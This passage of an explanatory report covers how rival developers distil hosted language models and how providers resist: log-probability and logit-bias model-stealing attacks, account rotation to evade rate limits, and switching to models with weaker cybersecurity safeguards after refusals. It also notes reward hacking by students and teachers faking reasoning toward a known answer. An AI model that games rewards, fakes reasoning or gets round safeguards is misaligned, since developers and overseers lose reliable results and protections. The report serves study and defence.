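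In practice, filtering matters less than one might expect from this arithmetic. Guha and colleagues collected 63,200 answers to mathematics questions from R1, reduced them to 31,600 in several ways, and trained a student on each set. The student trained on randomly chosen answers averaged 64.8% on mathematics tests, while the one trained on answers verified by a GPT model averaged 61.4%. In mathematics, programming and science, none of their filters clearly beat training on all the answers. This may be because a long solution with a wrong ending still contains many useful steps, or because a filter removes more solutions to hard questions than to easy ones.

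Zhang and colleagues studied this second problem. Their teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, found no correct solution in 64 tries for about 13% of the hard problems they tested from AIME 2025. Increasing the teacher's attempts at each training problem from 30 to 128 raised a 14-billion-parameter student's average on five tests only from 49.3% to 50.8%. Giving the teacher hints helped more. When a solution failed, they found the early step after which the teacher became much less certain, cut the solution there, and had the teacher continue with the correct answer in its prompt. Combined with simpler hints and training data ordered from easy to hard, this raised the student's average to 58.9%.

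A teacher model that is given the answer can use it in place of reasoning, for example by writing that the result must be 36 because that is the reference answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed solutions in which an unlikely step suddenly made the known answer seem certain. Without this filter, the student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.0% to 42.1%. Checking the final answer would not have caught these solutions, because they all reach the correct one.

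The method uses the teacher's token probabilities both to choose where to cut and in the filter, so a customer who receives only text could not reproduce it exactly. Precise cutting may not be essential, though, since the student still scored 50.2% on AIME 2024 when the researchers cut failed solutions at random points.

### Training on explained reasoning

A developer can also train a student on the teacher's explanations without checking where they end. For a problem x with reasoning r and final answer a, the fine-tuning loss has two parts:

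loss = −Σ_t log q(r_t | x, r_<t) − Σ_k log q(a_k | x, r, a_<k).

Here q is the student's probability for the next token, and r_<t is all the reasoning tokens before position t. In the f(40) example, the answer "15" is one or two tokens long and the derivation is perhaps 200, so nearly all of the training is on the steps. A student trained on the answer alone would have to work out for itself how to get from the question to 15.

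Because this method doesn't need known answers, it also suits tasks such as legal analysis or planning, where no program can check the result. But the student learns the teacher's mistakes as readily as its insights. If the interface hides the reasoning trace, a customer can still ask for an explanation in the visible reply. The explanation is usually a finished argument and may leave out the false starts and checks that led to it. Guo and colleagues similarly complain that solutions written by people often omit reflection and verification.

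On some tasks the student can benefit from a teacher's reasoning without seeing it. Chaganti (2026), in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise and label news articles. One teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and which reasons before it answers. The other was a Llama model of the same size that does not. The student trained only on their final outputs for about 400 articles. Three other language models then judged the summaries of 93 new articles against a list of eight yes-or-no checks:

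| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 88.6 | 75.1 |
| Model without reasoning | 68.8 | 56.9 |
| None (student before training) | | 56.3 |

The teachers differed by 20 points and their students by 18, and training on the weaker teacher produced no measurable gain. Chaganti attributes the gain from the stronger teacher to its reasoning. That is plausible, but distillation from R1 may also have changed other things about this teacher, such as how it writes. Either way, the student improved from finished summaries alone, so hiding the trace would not have prevented the gain.

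The untrained student scored 70.2 when its prompt included two or three examples, so training added only about five points beyond prompting. On the 22 shortest articles, the better teacher's students stayed faithful to the source 55% of the time, compared with 74% for the other teacher's students. Chaganti found that the better teacher's students invented details when an article gave them little material. The sample is too small for precise figures, but the result resembles the confident errors of the students in 2023.

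### The teacher as grader

When the teacher acts as a grader, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores them or picks the better of two. Reinforcement learning then makes the preferred attempts more likely. Because the student trains on its own text, it is less likely to pick up the teacher's phrasing. The teacher may also be able to judge a solution it could not have found, because checking is often easier than solving. For example, checking the answer f(40) = 15 only requires confirming that 40 × 15 equals 30 × 20.

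The developer can ask the teacher to grade every attempt, but must then keep querying it. To use fewer queries, the developer can instead collect a fixed set of the teacher's judgements and train a separate reward model to predict them. The reward model can then score any number of attempts without further access to the teacher.

Guo and colleagues describe how DeepSeek built such a reward model for helpfulness, with its own DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

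1. They took questions that did not call for long reasoning and gave DeepSeek-V3 two candidate replies to each.
2. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the order of the replies shuffled, because a judge may favour whichever comes first.
3. They averaged the four scores and kept only the pairs with a clear winner.
4. They made sure that preferred and rejected replies were of similar length overall, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long ones.

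This left 66,000 pairs, which means at least 264,000 judgements. A customer could follow the same steps with another company's model.

The main weakness is reward hacking, in which the student finds ways to score well without doing the task better. DeepSeek saw this when it trained for too long on the reward model's scores, so it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. For mathematics and programming, it relied on fixed rules instead. It found that language models graded reliably when they only had to compare a short answer with a known correct one.

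Grading can nevertheless transfer a lot of ability on hard problems, as it did in the earlier experiment with GPT-5.2 on competition mathematics.

### The teacher as author of tasks

A student that learns by reinforcement needs problems of suitable difficulty and a way to check its answers. Guo and colleagues conclude from R1 that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power matter more than large amounts of human annotation. A teacher can supply the questions and the means of checking them. Starting from the f(40) problem, it might write this one:

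*A function g on the positive numbers satisfies g(xy) = g(x)/y² for all x and y, and g(10) = 9. What is g(15)?*

The answer is 4, because g(x) = 900/x². The student can then practise on the problem by reinforcement learning, with 4 as the reference answer. R1's training used the following rule to decide how strongly to reinforce attempt i:

A_i = (r_i − mean of all rewards) / (standard deviation of all rewards),

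where r_i is the attempt's reward. DeepSeek made 16 attempts per question. If two of them are correct and each earns a reward of 1, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. Each correct attempt then gets a value of about 2.65, which makes it more probable, and each wrong one gets −0.38. A question that the student always solves teaches it nothing, just like one that it always fails. Good tasks are therefore ones that the student solves sometimes, and a teacher can adjust its problems until they fall in that range.

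The reference answers also have to be right. If the teacher gives 6 as the answer to the problem above, training will penalise every correct attempt. A developer can reduce such errors by having the teacher solve each problem several times and keeping only the problems where its answers agree, or by asking for programming tasks with tests that a computer can run.

There is less direct evidence for this method than for the others. Guha and colleagues found that questions written by a language model can be as useful as those written by humans. Training on the best model-written collection of mathematics problems led to an average score of 58.8% on mathematics tests, compared with 58.5% for the best human-written collection. Keeping only the questions that a model rated hardest, or answered at greatest length, added another four to six points in mathematics and programming. However, the researchers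 fine-tuned models on R1's solutions and did not test reinforcement learning.

### Distillation compared with direct reinforcement learning

A developer could also skip the teacher and let a small model learn from its own attempts. To test this, DeepSeek trained one version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. It fine-tuned another version on R1's outputs. Guo and colleagues report these scores for a single attempt:

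| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model won every comparison and came fairly close to its 671-billion-parameter teacher. A large model can evidently discover ways of reasoning that a smaller one does not find by itself in a training run of this length but can use once it has seen them. DeepSeek's early attempts with still smaller models also suggest this. Reinforcement learning on base models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised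 in mathematics succeeded, reaching 22.3%.

The comparison covers one model size and one reinforcement learning recipe, and a better recipe might narrow the gap. It also leaves out the cost of creating R1. The distilled model benefits from reinforcement learning already paid for on the larger model, which is why access to a strong teacher is valuable to a rival. DeepSeek also left out a final stage of reinforcement learning for the distilled models that it expected to help substantially, so the table doesn't show the most they can achieve. However, Guo and colleagues think that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

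### Why the strongest teacher is often not the best

In the summary study, the better teacher had the better student, but Guha and colleagues found the opposite when they compared R1 with QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba. R1 is the stronger model overall, leading by 23 points on JEEBench, a test based on an Indian engineering entrance exam, and by 8 points on GPQA Diamond. Yet the student trained on QwQ's solutions to mathematics problems averaged 71.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 64.8% for the student trained on R1's. QwQ's student also scored higher in programming, with 29.5% against 27.2%.

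The study does not establish why. The student was also a Qwen model from Alibaba, so QwQ's writing style may have been closer to the student's own. A mismatch in style may also explain why a larger mathematics teacher made a student worse in the earlier experiment.

A correct solution may also skip a step that the student cannot do. In the f(40) problem, a strong teacher might write "f(x) = 600/x" straight after the question. A small student trained on this is given the right formula but not the derivation of 600, and on the next problem it may state a formula just as confidently with the wrong number.

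*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for such gaps. The student receives the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and continues it four times from each point. Prefix recovery is the share of these 12 continuations that reach the right answer. If a student never succeeds from the 25% point, succeeds twice from the 50% point and always succeeds from the 75% point, its prefix recovery is 50%, and the step it cannot take is probably in the first half of the solution.

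They applied the test to 1,000 correct solutions, half of them chosen because the smallest student was likely to fail on them (fragile) and half because it was likely to succeed (robust):

| Student (Qwen3) | All solutions | Robust solutions | Fragile solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 71.0% | 94.0% | 48.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 91.9% | 99.1% | 84.8% |

The same solution can thus be good training material for one student and poor for another. The table probably overstates how much increasing the student's size narrows the gap between fragile and robust solutions, because the researchers chose the fragile ones for being hard for the smallest student, and the same ones may not be hard for another model.

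Li and colleagues also compared this with the benefit of distribution matching. Training with reverse KL divergence, using the next larger model as teacher, improved the 0.6-billion-parameter student by 4.3 points on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The 4-billion-parameter student gained nothing and the 8-billion one lost a point, although both still failed about half the problems. They conclude that matching helps most when a student struggles to follow correct solutions. But they trained the two larger students with LoRA and the smaller ones in full, which may account for part of the difference.

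The owner of a teacher can also adapt it to the student. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) first tried the obvious method of training the teacher to match the student's probabilities before distillation. With a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.5-billion-parameter student, this initially raised the student's accuracy on questions about dates from 30.2% to 38.5%. After 80 steps, though, the teacher had taken on the student's errors. Its accuracy had fallen from about 59% to 43.8%, and the student's had fallen to 29.0%.

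Their solution is to adapt the teacher by reinforcement learning, with a three-part reward. The reward rises when the teacher answers correctly and when its probabilities stay close to the student's, especially at the tokens where the two models differ most. It falls as answers get longer, but less for steps where either model is uncertain, because those steps matter most for training the student. On four reasoning tests, the adapted teacher stayed as accurate as before, and its student averaged 45.5%, compared with 39.2% for a student of the original teacher. With a second pair of models, the gain was smaller, from 24.1% to 27.1%. All these models are very small, so the size of the effect for a frontier teacher is unknown.

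Adapting a teacher in this way requires its weights, which a customer of a hosted model does not have. A customer can still try several teachers, ask for shorter or more detailed explanations, and train only on the solutions that suit the student. A customer could also use prefix recovery, which needs only the text of the teacher's solutions, a checker, and the student.

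## Choosing what the interface reveals

A provider that hosts a model chooses whether replies include log-probabilities and reasoning, how many requests a customer can make, which subjects the model refuses, and who can use it. The provider also chooses whether customers can set a logit bias, which adds a number to a chosen token's score to make that token more or less likely, and whether they can prefill a reply by writing its first words for the model to continue. For agents, which work by calling tools such as a file editor or a web search, the provider can also show or hide what the model writes between calls.

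| What the provider restricts | Effect on distribution matching | Effect on quality transfer | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities and logit bias | Very large: customers can only estimate probabilities from samples | Almost none | No confidence scores, less control over wording |
| Prefilling | Large: customers cannot make the teacher continue a student's text directly | Small: a partial solution can go in the prompt | Harder to enforce a format |
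| Full reasoning traces | Large for the reasoning, small for the visible answer | Moderate: answers, explanations and summaries remain | No full record of how the model reached an answer |
| Text between tool calls | Large for that text | Small: the tool calls and their results remain | Harder to follow an agent's work |
| Number of requests | Large for one account, small for a network of accounts | The same | Busy customers reach the limit |
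| Answers in chosen domains | Nearly complete in those domains | Large in those domains, small elsewhere | Specialists with good reasons meet refusals |
| Access to the strongest model | Complete for everyone without access | Large, unless a similar model is on general sale | Most customers go without |

### How an interface gave away part of a model

Until 2024, OpenAI and Google offered both log-probabilities and logit bias on some of their best models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the two features to recover the final layer of several OpenAI models. That layer turns a list of h internal numbers, g, into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

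z = W · g,

where W is a table of weights with one row per token and h columns. The vocabulary is much larger than h. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, every list of five scores would be a mixture of the same two columns of W. Anyone who had seen the lists for two unrelated prompts could build all later lists from them. The number of independent lists therefore reveals h, the model's width. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model on which the researchers tested the idea, the count stopped growing at about 2,048, which is its true width. The same lists also reveal W itself, except for a mixing of its columns that no output can show.

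The interfaces returned log-probabilities for only a few tokens at a time, but the researchers used logit bias to reconstruct the scores for the whole vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the final layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000. They saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the layers they had recovered.

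OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several remedies, each with a drawback. Removing logit bias would stop the attack, but some developers use it to keep replies in a required format. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve part of that use. Banning the combination of logit bias and log-probabilities would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt would require the provider to pool records of all its users' queries, which creates a privacy risk.

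OpenAI had already made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped returning log-probabilities for text that the customer supplied. That change probably matters more for distillation than the loss of a final layer, because on-policy distillation needs the teacher's scores for the student's text, and the feature would have given customers those scores.

### Why exact matching is now nearly impossible

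The newest hosted models reveal even less. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. The sample replies in *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, contain no log-probabilities either.

Google has reversed its position on log-probabilities. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a new feature of Gemini on the company's Vertex AI platform that would help developers build more reliable applications. Later, the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests for log-probabilities from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day but now produced an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another developer could still get log-probabilities from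 the older Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the two newer models. LossFunctionary asked in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* why Google's newer interface lacked them, and the reply was that this was "working as intended".

A little arithmetic shows what these restrictions do to someone who wants the teacher's exact probabilities. With log-probabilities and logit bias, the most efficient method Carlini and colleagues tested needed a quarter of a query per token. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is 25,000 queries to learn the full distribution at a single position. With logit bias alone, their best method would need about 370,000. With neither, a customer can only sample the same position n times and count. The standard error of an estimated probability p is then

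√(p(1 − p) / n),

so it takes about 2,100 samples to measure a probability of 30% to within one percentage point. Doing this at every position of a 200-token solution would take 420,000 samples, and a token with a probability of one in a million would probably never appear.

Even this crude counting requires every sample to start from the same point, which prefilling allowed. Libon and colleagues note that DeepSeek's interface still supports prefilling, while Anthropic dropped it with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that requests using it on those two models now return an error. Google's newer Gemini models also reject requests that end with a turn written for the model, according to EvoLink, which resells access to models. A customer can still paste a student's half-finished solution into the prompt and ask the teacher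 to go on, but the teacher then treats the solution as text in a request rather than as the start of its own answer.

Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers can still produce an approximate match, and the restrictions have even less effect on quality transfer. A customer who asks for f(40) still receives 15, and can still ask whether k = 20/30 is a mistake or request a hundred similar problems. The provider cannot remove these replies from the interface because they are the product the customer is paying for.

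Restricting the interface also inconveniences ordinary developers. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had used log-probabilities to score the model's confidence asks what to use instead. A program that reads invoices, for example, could have used such scores to decide which figures a person should check. Developers also used prefilling, which let them write the first characters of a reply, to control its format. Anthropic now advises them to specify the format in the system prompt.

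Fixing sampling settings involves a similar tradeoff. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach, citing Google's migration guide, reports that two recent Gemini models accept settings such as temperature but ignore them, so an application can lose control over how varied its replies are without warning. Carlini and colleagues had pointed out that free control of temperature could leak token scores. Fixing the settings does little to stop someone collecting solutions, though, because repeating a question can still produce a different answer.

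### Hidden reasoning and tool steps

A provider that hides the reasoning trace withholds something useful for both kinds of copying. If x is the question, r a reasoning trace and a the visible answer, then

p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(a | x, r).

The customer sees samples of a from the left-hand side. A student can learn to match these answers, but the samples don't show which r led to which a, so it has to develop its own way of getting from question to answer.

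All three companies now withhold the original trace. Recent Claude models return an empty reasoning field by default, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning that the customer's software sends back on the next turn so that the model can continue from it. Customers can turn on a summary, but Anthropic offers no setting that returns the original. Several of its models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the reply.

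Google's Gemini similarly returns only the final output by default, with optional summaries, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Google's *Thought signatures* describes the encrypted reasoning that passes between turns. Google at first showed users the full reasoning traces. Interconnects attributes the change to fear of distillation and notes that prominent early research on reasoning relied on those traces. OpenAI's interface also offers summaries and encrypted reasoning. Both settings appear in a sample request in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* (2026), a developer's complaint that concise summaries had started to come back empty.

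Later experiments show that summaries still contain enough to teach a student. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders have also sometimes recovered the hidden reasoning itself.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a newer safeguard, in which the interface returns an error unless encrypted reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every account. On several slightly older models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. The rule also affects honest developers who shorten long conversations to save money or change an agent's tools halfway through a task. They can let the interface discard the old reasoning,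 but the model may then write many more tokens, which they have to pay for. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI also changed how its interface preserves reasoning after a customer edits a conversation, but it gives no reason in its changelog.

Hiding the reasoning has other drawbacks. Anthropic's customers pay for every token of the trace, including those they never see. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking*, looked for the model's reasoning in the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found a 600-character encrypted signature but no text. McCanna warns developers to know this before promising anyone an audit trail. Showing summaries instead does have a benefit unrelated to copying, as Javaheri and colleagues cite evidence that summaries prevent a model from exposing passwords and access keys that appear in its reasoning.

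Some providers extend the same treatment to agents. *Fable 5 as an agent*, a post on the discussion site Hacker News, quotes a guide from Amazon, which also hosts Claude. According to the guide, Amazon's service summarises the text Fable 5 writes between tool calls. The poster objects that only the text at the end of a turn is certain to be the model's own. Someone supervising an agent might therefore miss its exact explanation for changing a file. Anthropic has since begun testing short progress updates that customers can read.

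This restriction probably protects less than hiding the main reasoning trace, because the customer's own software often has to run the tool calls. If an agent repairs a program by opening a file, changing two lines and running the tests, the customer's machine records each action and its result. A developer can train a student on that record, and the tests show whether the repair worked.

### A proof is useful to the mathematician and the copier

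Suppose a customer asks for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The model replies that if p₁, …, pₙ were all the primes, the number

N = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ + 1

would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. A mathematician needs the definition of N in order to check the argument. A student model can learn from the same line that it sometimes helps to construct a number that avoids everything on a list. With 4p₁p₂…pₙ − 1 in place of N, the same idea proves that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

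If the provider removes the definition of N, the proof becomes a worse training example for the copier, but it also leaves the mathematician with an assertion that nobody can check. This is the dual-use problem, in which the same content serves both legitimate users and copiers. Javaheri and colleagues, who also use the example of a proof, conclude that defences applied to single replies probably cannot prevent distillation. They add that competition discourages providers from degrading their answers, since customers would choose a better model over a better-protected one.

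Log-probabilities are easier to withhold because fewer customers need them. A mathematician does not need to know how likely the model was to begin with "Suppose" rather than "Assume", but someone training another model to match its output distribution does. Grades are the hardest to withhold because a reply that finds the error in a flawed proof is useful both to a lecturer and to a rival training a model.

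### Limits on the number of requests

If a provider cannot tell the two apart from one reply, it can limit how many replies each customer receives. The reward model described earlier, which DeepSeek trained on its own model's judgements, required at least 264,000 of them. At 100 requests a day, a single account would need more than seven years to collect that many from another company's model.

A developer can get around a per-account limit by using many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its models, accuses the Chinese developer Zhipu of rotating through 273 fraudulent accounts. With the same daily limit, 273 accounts could collect 264,000 judgements in ten days. A limit low enough to stop them would make the service useless to most businesses, so limits work best when the provider can also tell which accounts are working together.

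Smaller collections may be enough. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's safety assessment, the company defines a distillation attack as successful if the attacker obtains roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the resulting model improves on tests of high-risk agent skills, such as programming and cyber-offence.

Usage limits also tend to rise with spending. OpenAI has three usage tiers and moves an organisation up automatically as its total purchases grow. This suits growing businesses, but the limits therefore restrict a new start-up more than a well-funded group trying to copy the model.

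Google once applied a much tighter limit to requests with log-probabilities. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reached the daily maximum after three calls. Such a limit can make distribution matching impractical without affecting ordinary text requests, but the developer also found the feature unusable.

### Refusing in chosen domains

A provider can also refuse requests on whole subjects where it thinks the danger outweighs the loss to honest users. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, its strongest generally available model when it was released, using classifiers (separate models that screen the traffic) to block many requests about cybersecurity. Javaheri and colleagues doubt most defences of this kind but consider this one sensible.

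The best-known test of this approach is a case Anthropic labels GTG-16006. By Anthropic's account, researchers at Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, were preparing the model GLM 5.3 and used public records of software vulnerabilities to write capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a test system. They first tried to collect solutions from Fable, but its cybersecurity safeguards degraded the results and they eventually gave up. They then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. The other company's model solved the challenges, and Opus 4.6 mainly graded its answers.

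This is some evidence that refusals can hinder collection in a narrow field, but it comes from the company whose product the safeguards protect and relies on that company's reading of Zhipu's motives. It also shows that the collection moved elsewhere, so the protection a provider gets from refusing depends on what its competitors and its own older models will still answer. The commentary on rud.is calls GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, a restricted model with the same weights as Fable 5. That is one writer's opinion, but if it is right, losing access to Fable's answers did not stop Zhipu from building a very strong model.

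When a teacher model refuses questions in one domain, a student can still learn from its general reasoning in all the others. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distilling a frontier model can help a student gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the training exchanges contain little about either subject. A provider that blocks questions about software exploits may therefore still be teaching some of the underlying skill through ordinary programming work.

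Specialists with legitimate reasons to ask lose the most. A security team that wants to reproduce a flaw before repairing it sends much the same request as an intruder. Customers of Fable 5.1 can have a refused request passed to another model, but this helps only if that model is good enough for the task. Anthropic concludes, in discussing misuse in biology, that a classifier cannot reliably infer a person's intentions from highly technical questions, and that only users it has reason to trust should get frontier abilities in that field.

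### Releasing the strongest model to a few

Anthropic and OpenAI now sell some abilities on that basis. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.1, but Anthropic offers it only to approved customers of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. OpenAI provides specialised cybersecurity models to approved defenders through the Daybreak programme, and it provides GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, to approved organisations.

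Limited release denies outsiders the model's probabilities, answers, grades and tasks. Anthropic says it has observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, although it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories against its generally available models since February 2026. The contrast is encouraging but hard to interpret, because copiers may have been unable to get access or may have seen no need for it, since Fable offers the same abilities outside the blocked domains. Thieves can also steal approved customers' access keys, which Anthropic describes as a common way into its other models.

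Developers can protect a model most completely by not releasing it, since customers then cannot collect its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) mentions an internal Anthropic system, called Model 2, that the company, for whatever reason, has no plans to ship.

A provider could stop selling developers direct access to its best model and offer it only through its own applications. According to Interconnects, companies will probably consider this if they come to see distillation as an extreme risk, but no leading laboratory is likely to do it soon because a developer interface is too central to the business. People could also still copy the answers they see in the applications, though more slowly.

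## Altering outputs so that they teach less

Hiding a model's reasoning keeps it from honest customers as well as copiers. With output perturbation, the provider still shows the reasoning but changes it so that a student trained on it learns less. Researchers have done this by altering how the teacher picks its tokens, by retraining a small part of the teacher, or by editing the reasoning after the teacher generates it. In most of their tests, the copier fine-tunes a small student on whatever text the teacher returns.

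### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes the probabilities from which the teacher draws each token, favouring tokens that are already fairly likely but would make a student trained on them worse at a chosen task.

A provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy student, as a stand-in. Let w be the proxy's weights and q_w(y | c) the probability the proxy gives token y after the text so far, c. The provider chooses a loss ℓ(w) that measures how badly the proxy does at the task, such as its average loss on a large set of mathematics solutions. The defence is designed to raise this loss.

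If someone trained the proxy on token y with a small step size η, its weights would become

w′ = w + η ∇log q_w(y | c),

where the gradient ∇ lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. The damage done by that step is

Δ(y) = ℓ(w′) − ℓ(w).

A positive Δ means that learning the token makes the proxy worse. To compute it directly, the provider would need a separate gradient and a separate run through the whole set of solutions for every token in the vocabulary, and would have to repeat all of this at the next position. For a small step, however,

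Δ(y) / η ≈ ∇ℓ(w) · ∇log q_w(y | c).

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The gradient of the loss, g = ∇ℓ(w), is the same for every token and every prompt, so the provider computes it once and stores it. The gradient of log q_w still differs from token to token. Savani and colleagues avoid computing it by using the fact that the inner product is also the rate at which log q_w(y | c) changes when the weights move in the direction g. Moving them by a tiny multiple ε of g gives the finite-difference estimate

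Δ̂(y) = [log q_{w+εg}(y | c) − log q_w(y | c)] / ε.

A model computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary in one forward pass, so two passes, one through the proxy and one through a copy with the shifted weights, give the estimate for every token. Since g points towards higher loss, the shifted copy is a slightly worse student, and Δ̂ is positive for the tokens that the copy is more likely to produce than the proxy is.

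The teacher then samples from

p̃(y | c) = (1/Z) exp(log p(y | c) / T + λ Δ̂(y)),

where p is the teacher's own probability, T the temperature, λ the strength of the defence, and Z the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Savani and colleagues call Δ̂ a penalty, although a positive value makes the token more likely.

Suppose the teacher is about to open its solution for f(40) with either "Put x = 1" or "Consider f(1)", and treat each phrasing as a single token. Give the proxy just one weight, and let ℓ rise at a rate of 2 as that weight increases. If the proxy's log-probability changes at a rate of −1 for "Put x = 1" and 1.5 for "Consider f(1)", the penalties are −2 and +3. With T = 1 and λ = 0.1, the step works out as follows:

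| Phrasing | Teacher's probability | Penalty | Factor | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put x = 1" | 0.60 | −2 | e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| "Consider f(1)" | 0.40 | +3 | e^(0.3) ≈ 1.35 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The teacher now opens with "Consider f(1)" slightly more than half the time, and the solution can still be correct. But the formula sets no limit on the penalty. A penalty of 60 would multiply a nonsense token's weight by about 400, raising its probability from 0.001 to more than a quarter.

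### The first test

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. They tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on competition problems from MATH. When the defence was strong enough to lower the teacher's GSM8K accuracy to about 70%, training on the teacher's solutions made the student worse. Raising the sampling temperature instead had the same effect only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. The defence worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families, which matters because a provider has to guess which model a copier will use.

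Libon and colleagues estimate that the method lowers accuracy by about 20% for the teacher and 40% for the student, and they treat 70% as the lowest teacher accuracy at which it is still practical. That limit is lenient, because a teacher that falls from 90% to 70% gives three times as many wrong answers.

In a published example at a teacher accuracy of 82%, a solution about saving for a wallet reads normally except for a slip ("1000 minus 95", corrected at once) and an unexplained reference to "Stingy Betty". In another, at 71%, the reasoning for a question about a painter's sales contains the word "fiber" repeated, then a statement that the model's main role is to provide XML-RPC requests, a kind of message between computers. The worked solution that follows is clear and correct.

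### Building the defence into the teacher

Antidistillation sampling has to run the proxy for every token it sends to a customer. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, avoid this by fine-tuning the teacher in advance. They change only its final layer, which produces the token scores, and minimise

loss = −Σ_t log p(y_t | c_t) − λ Σ_t m_t · KL(p_t ‖ q_t).

The first sum keeps the teacher close to a set of its own earlier solutions. The second rewards it for moving its probabilities p_t away from those of a proxy student, q_t. The mask m_t is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for the final answer, so the second sum affects only the reasoning. The method assumes that small models learn best from text resembling what small models already write. The earlier result in which QwQ taught a student better than the stronger R1 is consistent with this assumption but doesn't establish it.

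In Li and colleagues' tests, the defence changed the accuracy of the same 7-billion-parameter teacher by between −2.4 and +1.5 points on four benchmarks. A Gemma student with one billion parameters lost 20 to 39 points, and a Llama student of similar size lost 9 to 21. The paper describes the baseline both as students of the undefended teacher and as students without any distillation, so it is unclear how much of the loss is damage from the defence and how much is the missing benefit of distillation. The defence's strength, λ, is also hard to set. When they roughly tripled it from its default, the accuracy of both teacher and student fell to nearly zero.

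In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reran DOGe with its official code and got much weaker results. Some runs reduced the teacher to about 31% accuracy. In the usable runs, the teacher scored 83% to 87% and the students scored 55% to 57%, about the same as students trained on undefended solutions to GSM8K. The researchers were comparing DOGe with their own method, but the results suggest that DOGe needs careful tuning.

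Their own method leaves the teacher's weights alone and trains a small add-on, or adapter, that corrects its token scores:

1. They collect the teacher's solutions and measure how well a proxy student predicts them.
2. They shift the proxy's weights slightly in the direction that makes its predictions worse.
3. They train the adapter to pull the teacher's probabilities towards those of the worsened proxy, most strongly at positions where that proxy is uncertain.
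4. They also train it to stay close to the original teacher, and in both steps they compare only the 50 likeliest tokens, which discourages nonsense.

Protecting the solutions and preserving their quality can require opposite changes to the adapter. Dao and colleagues therefore compute a new weight for the protective part at every update:

λ = max(0, 0.5 − (g_u · g_a) / ‖g_a‖²),

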